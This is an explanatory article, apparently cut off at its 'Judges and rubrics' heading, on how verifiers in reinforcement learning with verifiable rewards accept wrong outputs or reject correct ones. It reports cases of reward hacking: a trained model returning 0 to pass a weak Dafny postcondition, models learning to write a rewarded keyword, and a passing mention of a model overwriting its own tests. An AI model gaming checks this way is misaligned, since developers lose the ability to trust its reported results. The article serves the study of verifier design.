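# Specification gaming when a verifier covers only part of the valid outputs

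## Background: rewards computed by a program

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method of training language models in which a program grades the model's outputs. The program, or *verifier*, may compare a final answer with an answer key, run code against tests, or check a formal proof. It returns a reward, usually 1 for an output it accepts and 0 for one it rejects, and training then makes outputs like the accepted ones more frequent. Developers use RLVR mostly for mathematics and programming, where verifiers are easy to write and quick to run.

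Specification gaming, a subject older and broader than RLVR, occurs when a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what the designer wanted. RLVR leaves room for it because a verifier seldom tests the whole task. It tests a property that correct outputs share, or recognises only some ways of writing a correct answer. The set of outputs it accepts therefore differs from the set of correct outputs, and training pushes the model towards the accepted set.

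### One round of training

A language model first learns to predict how a passage continues by training on a large body of text. It then assigns a probability to every possible output for a given prompt, and reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution the *policy*. Reinforcement learning changes the policy by trial and error. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of collecting outputs, computing their rewards, updating the policy, and starting again with the updated policy. An error in one round's rewards can carry over into later rounds because each update changes the outputs collected in the next round.

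A widely used algorithm for the update is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An example question, from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" The answer is 77. The training program samples several outputs, say four, from the current policy. The outputs differ because sampling is random. Suppose their final answers are 77, 58 (the model left out 19), 78 (it counted 1 as a prime) and 100 (it included 23). The verifier extracts each final answer, compares it with 77, and returns the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0.

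GRPO then converts each reward into an *advantage*, which measures how well an output did against the others for the same prompt:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

Here r_i is the reward of output i, and mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Final answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
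|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 58 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 78 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 100 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

(Some implementations divide by n − 1 when they compute the standard deviation, as Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, does in its online course. The advantages then come out at 1.5 and −0.5. The signs and proportions stay the same.)

The last step changes the model's weights. For each output, the update takes the direction of weight change that would make that output more probable and multiplies it by the advantage. Lambert explains that a positive advantage makes the output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. After this round, the model is slightly more likely to write the text that led to 77 and slightly less likely to write the other three outputs.

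Because the advantage is relative to the group, an output receives a large advantage when it is the only one accepted. In a group of G outputs, that advantage is √(G − 1), which is 1.73 for four outputs and 3.87 for sixteen, the group size in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model of that name. If the verifier accepts every output or none, all the rewards equal the mean and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, that such groups are common even when the verifier is correct.

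GRPO also gives the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in an output. If a model reaches 77 through two mistakes that cancel out, GRPO reinforces the mistakes as much as it would a sound derivation. The formula's only input is the reward, so Gupta and Joshi interpret GRPO as amplifying whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong outputs.

Two other parts of the algorithm restrain the update. Clipping limits how much a single step can gain by changing an output's probability. A penalty discourages the model from moving away from a reference copy, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Both slow changes to the policy, and neither depends on whether an output is right. The penalty can be very weak. When training R1-Zero, the first model described in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek set its coefficient to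 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest policy every 400 steps. Lambert observes that many later reasoning runs omit the penalty.

### Three kinds of verifier

Gupta and Joshi sort verifiers by what they compare an output with, which gives three groups.

*Answer checkers* compare a final answer with a reference. The checker has to find the answer first, so the model is usually prompted to put it in a fixed place, such as a box in mathematical notation. The checker then converts the answer to a standard form and tests whether it equals the reference by matching strings, allowing a small numerical tolerance, or using computer algebra. Computer algebra is useful because equal answers can be different strings, such as 1/2 and 0.5.

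*Execution-based checkers* run the output. For programming tasks, they run the code against unit tests, which specify what it should return for particular inputs. Lambert's example is a function fib(n) for the Fibonacci numbers, with tests that fib(0) is 0, fib(1) is 1, and fib(10) is 55. In the simplest scheme, the reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise, though some developers give partial credit for the share that pass. Proof checkers are also execution-based. In a language such as Lean, a mathematician or a model writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program at the core of the system checks that every step follows from the rules of logic.

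*Model-based verifiers* are language models that judge the output, generally against a reference answer. Some are general-purpose models with a suitable prompt, and others are trained specifically to verify. Developers use them where answers take too many forms for a rule to recognise, as in medicine or much of science. The word "verifier" applies only loosely, since the checker is again a neural network that learned its standard from examples.

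### The name and the spread of the method

Training on checked answers predates the term RLVR. Lambert lists works from 2022 and 2023 that used known correct answers to improve the written reasoning of language models. The term comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for the later stages of training a language model, which Lambert co-authored. The Tülu team started from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method at the time. In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs, a second neural network (the *reward model*) learns to predict which one they would prefer, and its score serves as the reward. The team replaced the reward model with a verification function, which gave a reward of 10 if the answer was correct and 0 otherwise, and kept the rest. They updated the model with PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO descends.

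The training set held roughly 30,000 prompts. Some were mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH, and the others were instructions with a constraint that a program can test, such as a minimum length. The gains were modest. The smaller of the two main models, with 8 billion parameters, improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH.

The team first planned to call these "ground truth" rewards. Lambert explains that they chose "verifiable" because it covers both mathematics and programming. A mathematics problem usually has one correct answer to compare with, but a programming task has many correct solutions, so the trainer uses a function to check each output. The term therefore doesn't distinguish between comparing an output with the correct answer and running a test that correct solutions happen to pass.

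*DeepSeek-R1* made the method popular. OpenAI had released a reasoning model, o1, some months earlier, but DeepSeek published both its training procedure and its model's weights. Its R1-Zero model learned to reason from rule-based rewards alone, without human-written examples of reasoning. It received one reward for accuracy (a matching final answer, or code that passed a set of test cases) and another, of equal weight, for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right tags. Its accuracy on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Training took 10,400 steps with 512 outputs each, or more than five million graded outputs, and a grader that needs very little compute is a big advantage at that scale.

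Other developers followed within months. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, posted in December 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy attributed most of that year's progress in capability to this new stage of training, which used computing power that laboratories had originally intended for learning from text.

### Why a program looked hard to game

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Their example is a student who gets marks for correct homework by copying a classmate's answers. The marks are accurate because the answers are right, but the teacher wanted the student to learn the material. When such behaviour arises in training an AI system, researchers often call it *reward hacking*. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification rather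 than the learning algorithm. They add that a better algorithm can make the problem worse, because it may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would have missed.

Goodhart's law describes the general problem. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Lambert applies the law to the reward models used in RLHF. A reward model approximates what people like, and it is most accurate for outputs similar to its training data. Training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, which eventually includes outputs that the reward model overrates. The score keeps rising while the quality of the outputs first improves and then declines. Lambert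 regards this as unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is itself learned.

This experience explains much of the confidence in programs. DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of its reasoning tasks because it had found them susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them took a lot of compute. It used them to make R1 helpful and harmless in general conversation, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on the preference reward risked reward hacking. A rule that compares an answer with 77 contains no learned approximation to exploit. Karpathy described the rewards of RLVR as "objective (non-gameable)" and gave this as the reason developers could train against them for so long. Lambert writes that most set-ups for mathematics and code do not use a learned reward model because models are robust to over-optimisation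 in these domains. Srivastava and Aggarwal, in a survey that Gupta and Joshi discuss, go further and present RLVR as effectively eliminating reward hacking, arguing that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

The argument works well as a comparison between rules and learned reward models, but it concerns only the reliability of the check, and a perfectly reliable marker did not stop the student from copying homework. *Tulu 3* itself also contains an early sign of trouble. When the team loosened the KL penalty and let the policy move further from its starting point, average scores across their benchmarks typically fell. The team also reported over-optimisation on the prompts with constraints, where the program tests only one feature of a text.

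A function can pass Lambert's three Fibonacci tests without computing the Fibonacci sequence. If it returns 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10, and 0 for every other input, it receives a reward of 1. The tests are correct and the computer evaluates them correctly, but they cover only three inputs. This raises the question of what training does to a model when the check is exact but covers only part of the task.

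## Correct outputs and accepted outputs

The verifier rewards the function that returns the right Fibonacci number for three inputs and 0 for all others, even though that function is wrong. Two sets describe such cases in general, both drawn from all the outputs a model could write for a given prompt. The *correct set*, C, contains the outputs that do what the task's designer intended. The *accepted set*, A, contains the outputs that the verifier rewards. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of language models as verifiers, likewise starts with a non-empty set of correct solutions for each problem and a verifier that returns 0 or 1 for each proposed solution.

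| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct output** | reward as intended | rejected valid answer |
| **Incorrect output** | accepted error | no reward, as intended |

An *accepted error* is an incorrect output that the verifier accepts (in A but not in C), and a *rejected valid answer* is a correct output that it rejects (in C but not in A). Statisticians call these false positives and false negatives. A *coverage gap* is any mismatch between A and C. A verifier can make both errors at once. For example, if an answer key wrongly gives 58 as the sum of the primes below 20, the checker accepts 58 and rejects the correct answer, 77.

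The sets of correct and accepted outputs don't change during training. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) model training as changing only how often the policy samples from each part. They also assume that the verifier accepts every correct output, so the only errors left to study are incorrect outputs that it accepts. This assumption suits test suites better than answer checkers, which often fail to recognise a right answer.

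Researchers who work on formal specifications use the older terms "sound" and "complete" for these properties, but they disagree about which is which. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, call a specification sound if it admits only intended behaviour and complete if it admits all intended behaviour. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls a specification sound if it rejects no valid program and complete if it rejects the invalid ones.

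### Absolute value from −5 to 5

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the absolute value of an integer from −5 to 5, and the verifier tests it at 0, 3 and 5. If we count only functions whose outputs are also integers from −5 to 5, there are 11¹¹ (about 285 billion), because each of the 11 inputs has 11 possible outputs. The tests fix the output at three inputs and leave the other eight free, so 11⁸ = 214,358,881 functions pass, of which only one returns the absolute value for every input.

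"Return x" also passes because it gives 0, 3 and 5 at the tested inputs, but it is wrong at all five negative inputs. Each test at a new input divides the number of accepted functions by 11, though whether "return x" still passes depends on which input the developer adds.

| Tested inputs | Accepted functions | Does "return x" pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 5 | 214,358,881 | yes |
| 0, 3, 5, −1 | 19,487,171 | no |
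| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 161,051 | yes |
| all eleven | 1 | no |

Six tests on non-negative inputs let through far fewer wrong functions than four tests that include −1, but they still miss the most likely mistake, "return x". Error rates can mislead in the same way. The original three tests reject all but one in 1,331 of the possible functions, which would be excellent if functions were drawn at random, but a language model tends to write short, plausible programs such as "return x".

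A model outputs the text of a program, and many texts can compute the same function. For example, abs(x), max(x, −x) and "x if x ≥ 0, otherwise −x" all compute the absolute value, and renaming variables or adding comments produces unlimited further correct texts. A verifier that compared the output with one reference text would accept no wrong program, provided the reference was right, but it would reject nearly every correct one. For this task, the test suite's accepted set is far larger than C, and the text matcher's is far smaller.

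### Why the two sets differ

Most tasks have too many correct outputs, in too many forms, for anyone to list. A verifier that recognises only some of the forms rejects valid answers in the others, and one that tests only for a property that correct outputs share accepts wrong answers that also have it.

Answer checkers mostly compare the form of answers, so they fail to recognise valid answers that their conversion to a standard form doesn't handle. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tests checkers by rewriting reference answers in ways that preserve their mathematical meaning by construction, so every rejection is provably an error and no human has to judge it. Better conversion reduces these errors but can't eliminate them in general, because no algorithm can decide in every case whether two formulas are equal once they may combine a variable with π, exponentials, sines and absolute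 values.

Testing a property is more natural when correct outputs have no standard form. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which a model has to find a logical rule that explains labelled examples. Reordering a rule's conditions or renaming its variables doesn't change its meaning, so evaluators usually check only whether the rule labels the examples correctly. Every correct rule passes this check, but so does an output that only lists each example's label.

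In the absolute-value task, a developer could close the gap by testing all eleven inputs. But a function of one 64-bit integer has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ inputs, which would take 585 years to test at a billion per second. Analysing the program's text instead of running it doesn't solve the problem either, because Rice's theorem, a 1951 result in computability theory, shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it computes a given function. A developer could require each program to come with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. This would remove the accepted errors if the specification were right, but it would also reject correct programs that came without a proof.

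### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

Some verifier errors have no pattern that a model could learn. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares a verifier with an *oracle*, which always returns the true verdict but is usually too expensive or unavailable outside experiments. An error is *random* if, given the oracle's verdict, it doesn't depend on the prompt or the output. For example, a faulty test server might pass one failing program in a hundred, whatever the program contains. The model's output can't change those odds, so the error rate stays constant during training.

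An error is *systematic* if it depends on some feature of the prompt or the output. Egashira and colleagues built verifiers that rewarded any output containing the word "python", and others that rejected correct answers containing a common formatting mark. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid such errors, so their rates can change as the policy changes. Systematic errors also occur unintentionally. Xin found a checker that never accepted an answer off by one when the correct value was below 10,000, but always did from 10,000 upwards, because the error it allowed grew in proportion to the correct value.

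Gupta and Joshi call a systematic accepted error *exploitable* if the policy can produce it often enough for training to reinforce it. Exploitability therefore depends on the model as well as the verifier. Egashira and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with the verifier that rewarded "python". The model never wrote the word during training, and it learned much as it would have with a correct verifier. Two other models learned to write the word under the same rule, but they did not exploit it when the verifier rewarded it only half the time.

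Another experiment rewarded wrong answers whenever the output's length fell within a chosen interval. The models hit most of these intervals too rarely for the flaw to matter much. They more often hit wide intervals and intervals around 300, which was close to the average output length under a correct verifier. By the same reasoning, most of the 214 million functions that pass the absolute-value tests are harmless, because a model is unlikely to write a function that returns the right values at 0, 3 and 5 and arbitrary values elsewhere. However, a model could easily write "return x".

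### Three faults behind a gap

It is hard to tell from a gap between C and A what went wrong. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a guide from a Georgetown University policy research centre, distinguishes the task a designer wants, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system actually does. In RLVR it helps to divide the specified objective further, into the task as stated to the model, the check as designed, and the code that implements the check. Part of what the designer wants can be lost at each step from the intention to the code.

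*The stated task is weaker than the intent.* In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) imagines a factoring specification that requires a program to produce numbers A and B whose product is a given number C. A program that answers 1 and 14 for the input 14 meets it. If the designer adds that neither factor may be 1, the next version can answer −1 and −14. Checking the program against the specification won't reveal the problem, because the problem is in the specification. A statement can also be ambiguous. Lahiri's example is the instruction to remove duplicates from a list, which could mean turning 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 into 1, 2, 3, 4 or removing both copies of 2 to leave 1, 3, 4.

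*The verifier is weaker than the stated task.* The three absolute-value tests have this fault, and formal specifications can have it too. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the common elements of two lists, which required every element of the result to appear in both lists and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it. Dai and colleagues asked a language model 30 times to formalise the task of finding the last position at which a list's value drops below the one before it, or returning −1 if there is no drop. The most common specification, produced in eight attempts, accepted the right position but also accepted −1 for any list. Only five attempts were correct. The flawed version therefore passes a program whose loop stops one step early and misses the drop in 6, 0, 1, 2, 3.

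*The verifier's code has a bug.* Here the developer designed the right check and implemented it badly. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, collects examples such as a mathematics checker that takes the first number anywhere in the output as the answer, and a code checker that treats printed text as though the function had returned it. The first would reward an output that mentions 77 in passing and concludes with 58. Proof checkers have bugs too. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, report that in versions of Lean before 4.20 a command named "apply?" could report success although Lean's trusted core, the kernel, had never checked the theorem. The bug turned up in at least three proofs credited to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2. (A model that overwrites its own tests is doing something different, since it changes the accepted set instead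 of finding a weak point in it.)

The distinction matters when choosing a repair. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that reviewing a dataset won't fix a kernel bug, and restricting which proof commands a model may use won't restore an assumption missing from a theorem. More tests would expose "return x", but they would still accept Smith's 1 and 14 if every test only multiplied the two factors.

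Specifications can also be too strict, and sometimes a single clause is both too strict and too loose. Smith considers a contract for a refrigerator that must keep its interior between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius. A plastic bag at the right temperature would meet that requirement, but a good refrigerator would fail it if the customer unplugged it or ran a toaster inside.

### Cases that turn on the intention

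The code "return x" is clearly not a correct absolute-value function. Other outputs are harder to classify because their correctness depends on what the designer wanted from the task.

Suppose a model answers the absolute-value task with a table of the correct outputs for the eleven integers from −5 to 5. No test on those inputs could distinguish the table from abs(x). If the designer wanted correct values on that range, the table is correct. If the range stood in for all integers, or if the purpose was to teach the model the definition, the table is an accepted error. The first standard is *extensional* because it depends only on the results, and the second is *intensional* because it also depends on the rule that produces them. The label lists that Helff and colleagues found are easier to judge. Their prompt explicitly asked for a rule that captured the underlying pattern, so a list didn't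 meet the stated task, and the verifier was at fault for accepting it.

Whether a right answer from wrong reasoning counts as correct, such as 77 reached through two mistakes that cancel out, depends on what the designer wants to reward. Gupta and Joshi note that the intended reward is usually correctness of the final answer, and that this "is already a choice". If the designer wants valid reasoning, the same output becomes a false positive under the same verifier. The faulty derivation doesn't matter to someone who only needs the sum, but it matters to someone training a model to reason, because the model will meet problems where the mistakes don't cancel.

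A formal proof can be valid without solving the intended problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found an example in CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems written in Lean. An early version of one problem was meant to assume that a number N was the smallest period of a sequence, but the condition used to express this could easily be refuted in Lean. The theorem's assumptions were therefore contradictory, and since anything follows from a contradiction, it had a trivial proof. Lean's kernel was right to accept this proof, which is a correct answer to the formal statement but an accepted error if judged against the original problem. The kind of fault depends on what the model was given. If it saw only the Lean code, the stated task was weaker than the intended one. If it saw the problem in words and the Lean code served as the check, the verifier was weaker than the stated task.

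A trivial definition within a proof does not necessarily make the theorem trivial. Levent Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released on 20 November 2026, contains a geometric condition defined as just "True", and a critic named Nielsen concluded that the whole proof was a tautology. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, compiled all 175,187 files and found that the final theorem is the standard formal statement of the hypothesis and depends only on three axioms used throughout Lean's mathematical library. Schiller separates three questions: whether a statement follows from the axioms, whether the checking program is sound, and whether the statement means what people take it to mean. An empty intermediate step affects none of these, whereas the CombiBench theorem fails on the third.

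Whether an output with a formatting error is valid also depends on what the format is for. Suppose the prompt asks for the answer in a box and the model writes "The sum is 77" without one. If the box only helps the checker find the number, the checker rejects a valid answer when it gives a reward of 0. If another program will read the contents of the box, the output is useless and 0 is the correct reward. Ray saw the opposite when testing Math-Verify, an open-source answer checker. It accepted all ten outputs that had the right value somewhere in their prose but lacked the final-answer marker that Ray required. Ray counts them as false positives only relative to this stricter requirement. A second checker rejected all ten, but it could read fewer formats.

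### Whether "correct" is ever fixed

If these verdicts depend on the designer's intention, a critic might say that "correct" is never fixed and that an accepted error is just an output somebody came to dislike. Smith argues a version of this point, asking whether a correct program does what we told it to do, what we wanted, or what, in hindsight, it should have done. In his example, the people want peace, the president takes this to mean a strong defence, and the request passes through officials and contractors until a technician writes a program about the voltage on a wire. It isn't obvious whose intention should count. Smith concludes that a "proof of correctness" shows only that a program and a specification are consistent with each other, which he thinks computer scientists should call "relative consistency".

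The critic is right that nobody can recover C from the verifier. Moya and colleagues prove this for verifiers that accept every correct output. The rewards and training records would be the same however the accepted outputs were divided into correct and incorrect ones. For example, the tests at 0, 3 and 5 fit both the intention "return the absolute value" and the intention "return the input unchanged".

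C is still not arbitrary. Once the designer has settled what the task is for, that purpose determines whether "return x" is correct, even if a model has found a clever way to pass. *Computational Intention*, a paper in the philosophy of computer science, distinguishes the content of a specification from the act of taking it as a specification. A developer can take the same three tests as a sample of the task or as the whole task. If they are the whole task, there are by definition no accepted errors, but the developer can't claim that a high reward shows the model computing absolute values. Disputes about reward hacking usually arise because a developer wants to make that claim.

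Users can still be unsure what a program should do in unusual cases. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that shows users test cases on which candidate programs disagree. For a program that finds the shared elements of two lists, the user approves the answer [2, 3] for [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], then rejects [2, 2] for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3]. Users can also reply that a case is undefined, and many have probably never thought about repeated elements before being asked. Until they decide, an output that differs only on such a case is neither clearly correct nor clearly an accepted error.

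Counting a verifier's errors requires making these decisions first or using a substitute for them. Ray uses a stricter verifier, which accepted no incorrect outputs in the study. Ray limits this result to the generated test cases and warns that it doesn't extend to every output a model might write.

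## How often verifiers err, and in which direction

Researchers can count a verifier's errors by comparing its verdicts with those of a stricter program, a stronger language model or a person. The error rate they report depends heavily on the denominator they choose. *Recall* is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, so a verifier with a recall of 86% rejects 14% of correct outputs. *Precision* is the share of accepted outputs that are correct.

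Precision depends on the model as well as the verifier. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct solution and 10% of wrong ones. If a weak model solves 100 problems out of 1,000, the verifier accepts those 100 solutions and 90 wrong ones, for a precision of 53%. If a strong model solves 900, the verifier accepts those 900 solutions and 10 wrong ones, for a precision of 99%.

### Answer checkers

Checkers that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Xin started from 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and collected 307,420 verdicts from four configurations of widely used checkers. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites that kept an answer's meaning. Most of the failures had little to do with mathematics. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of one configuration's failures, and a typical case was an expression that passed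 until Xin put a full stop after it. Another configuration never rejected an equivalent answer it could process, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of equivalent answers. Xin's percentages aren't error rates for training, because models don't produce all these variants equally often.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured a verifier's rejections of real model outputs. They used a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to generate four responses to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems, then graded the responses with Prime Verifier, a common rule-based checker. It rejected 226,000 responses that had an answer in the required box. Two language models regraded these, and a response counted as correct only if both judged it correct. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejected responses, or 38.5%, were correct. Xu and colleagues checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found one mistake.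 They did not hand-check the responses that the two models had left as incorrect, so the count could be too low.

The abstract of *TinyV* describes the 38% as a share of all model-generated responses, a much stronger claim. With four responses to each problem, there were over a million responses, so the 87,000 errors are less than 9% of the total. The share is higher on hard problems. When Xu and colleagues trained models on 5,000 challenging questions, Prime Verifier wrongly rejected about 20% of outputs on average. Early in training, it rejected every output for half the prompts, while the language models rejected every output for only 35%. This difference matters in GRPO because the model learns nothing from a group with no accepted output.

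The most common cause was ordinary language in the response or in the reference answer. Formatting came next, followed by differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of "3 hours" against "180 minutes" and, in geometry, 0.5π against 90°. A rule could handle any one of these, but only if its author anticipated it.

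Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers on four mathematics datasets, using GPT-4o to judge which answers were correct. GPT-4o agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 200. All three checkers had a precision above 99%, but their average recall was 86%, and it fell to 78% on the hardest dataset. These conditions were favourable, since the datasets contain short answers and their makers had mostly chosen problems that rules could check. Recall was also lower for stronger models, which Huang and colleagues attribute to difficult problems that only those models solve and whose answers the rules often misjudge. A checker can therefore reject a larger share of correct answers as models improve.

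A policy can adapt to such rejections, because they usually depend on the form of the answer. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that learned to answer in Chinese when a checker rejected answers in English, and another that learned to add the box that its checker required. Neither change affects the quality of the mathematics. They do harm only if the user minds the new format, as a reader of English presumably would if the answers were in Chinese.

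### Unit tests

Test suites mostly err by accepting wrong programs, and researchers can estimate how many get through by adding tests. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2023 study that expanded the tests of HumanEval, a widely used set of short Python problems, by a factor of 80. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes, fell by up to 28.9%. The study also found faults in 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions.

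Additional tests can be wrong as well. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, the original tests of MBPP, a similar benchmark, accepted 15.3% of the base-model programs that an extended suite rejected. The researcher inspected these programs and found that only about half were wrong. Treating the extended suite as always correct would therefore have made the original tests' rate of false acceptances look about twice as high as it was.

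*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) states that 60% of the programs that pass the tests of APPS, a large collection of programming problems, are wrong, which is a precision of 40%. The introduction gives this figure as a reason for writing better tests, without specifying which programs it describes. A stronger model would have a higher precision on the same tests, so the figure isn't a fixed property of APPS. The paper also states that 46% of the programs that pass the tests of CodeContests, another collection, compute the right results but are too slow for the original problem's time limit.

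He et al. explain why slow programs pass the tests. In one example, a program must compute the total length of the paths from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks each path edge by edge, so its running time grows with the number of nodes times the depth of the tree. Random trees are shallow, so with 100,000 nodes the program needs at most a few million steps. If the nodes form a single chain, it needs about five billion. A random generator would practically never produce a chain, so a test author has to construct one deliberately.

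For their own tests, He and colleagues obtained the true verdicts by submitting programs to the competition websites, which hold the official tests. He, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HardTestGen*, a later presentation of the work, compare the precision of several suites on programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

| Test suite | Difficulty 3 | Difficulty 4 and above | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
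| CodeContests | 39.3% | 10.8% | 51.6% |
| TACO | 53.8% | 17.8% | 61.0% |
| HardTests | 70.8% | 55.9% | 79.2% |

On the hardest problems, more than four in five programs that pass the TACO tests are wrong. Precision falls with difficulty partly because, as described above, a 7-billion-parameter model writes few correct programs for hard problems, so wrong ones make up more of those that pass. This doesn't explain the differences within a column, where the programs come from the same model. Even with the improved tests, precision is only 55.9% in the hardest group.

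Error rates also depend on who writes the tests. Gupta and Joshi report that in an attempt to repair weak tests for software-engineering tasks, 61.9% of the tests written by a language model were defective and rejected the known correct solution. They also searched for wrong patches that pass, and found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. Because the search was deliberate, this figure is weak evidence of how often an ordinary model would produce such a patch.

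### Formal specifications

A prover can check a program for every possible input, which removes the main weakness of testing. The programmer writes a *postcondition* that states what the program must achieve, and the prover checks that the code guarantees it. If the postcondition is too weak, wrong programs can still pass.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) ran into this problem when training a 7-billion-parameter model to write verified programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. The tasks were APPS problems translated into Dafny for an earlier benchmark. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the prover, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. Tan had anticipated some cheating and gave no reward to programs that changed the specification or switched off verification.

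The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Since a program that fails verification can earn at most 0.1, at least 53% of the programs must have passed the prover. Tan examined the outputs for five of the held-out tasks and found very short programs. One task, about packing cowbells, had a postcondition that required only a nonnegative result, and the model's program returned 0 for every input. Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its specification defined a helper function that computed ab − a − b + 1 and required the result to equal the helper's value, so the model's program called the helper.

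The cowbell program is wrong by any reasonable standard. The farm program returns the right area for every input, and it counts as an accepted error only because Tan wanted the model to work out the algorithm, which the prompt had revealed. The prover's verdict was correct in both cases.

Tan next asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate tasks for difficulty, how faithfully the specification matched the natural-language problem, and how much of the solution the specification leaked. The filter kept 1,149 of the 2,334 tasks in the earlier benchmark. It kept only 196 of the 677 APPS translations, the lowest share of any source. The filter also removed easy tasks, so not every discarded specification was faulty. Some leakage remained because Tan chose not to require a leakage score of zero.

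| Training run | Before training | Best held-out reward | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS translations, unfiltered | 0.022 | 0.581 | 0.539 |
| Whole benchmark, filtered | 0.003 | 0.247 | 0.097 |

The drop in reward from 0.581 to 0.247 can't be used to measure how much of the reward came from gaming, because Tan changed the source of the tasks, the output format and the held-out set between the runs, and removed the easiest tasks. The fair way to measure the gaming would be to score the first model's programs by whether they solve the original problems. Inspecting five tasks is enough to establish that gaming occurred, but not how much of the 0.581 it explains.

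Language models also often write weak specifications. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) gave models Java methods and had them write specifications that a verifier would accept. Of the 14,936 accepted specifications, 22.7% had no postcondition, so they placed no requirement on the result. Only 35.6% both held for most valid executions and rejected most wrong outputs. The share of accepted specifications with no postcondition was 2.6% for one family of prompts and 35.7% for another.

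In one of their examples, the accepted specification errs in both directions. The method swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The specification requires a lowercase letter to become some capital letter, so it would allow "a" to become "Q", and it allows any result for the other characters it covers. It also excludes "+" and "~" as inputs, though the method handles them correctly.

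Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five Lean benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 formal mathematics problems in all. Their programs searched for risky patterns and reported 4,833 findings. Many of these patterns come from Lean's arithmetic conventions, under which 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers and 2/0 is also 0. Someone who forgets this can write a theorem that looks right but means something else. For 398 of the findings, the programs also proved the defect, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that the assumptions contradict each other. The other findings are warnings, and the same problem can appear several times because the variants overlap, so dividing 4,833 by 10,000 would not give an error rate.

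Theorems with contradictory assumptions, like the early one from CombiBench, raise scores, whereas a false theorem lowers them because no output can prove it. One problem in ProverBench asks for a proof that every integer solution of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy satisfies x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u stands for y − 2x. The source had swapped x and u in the second equation. With x = 0 and y = 1, the first equation holds, but the second would make √3 a power of 2 + √3, which is impossible. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that correcting such statements could raise or lower scores.

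### Judges and rubrics

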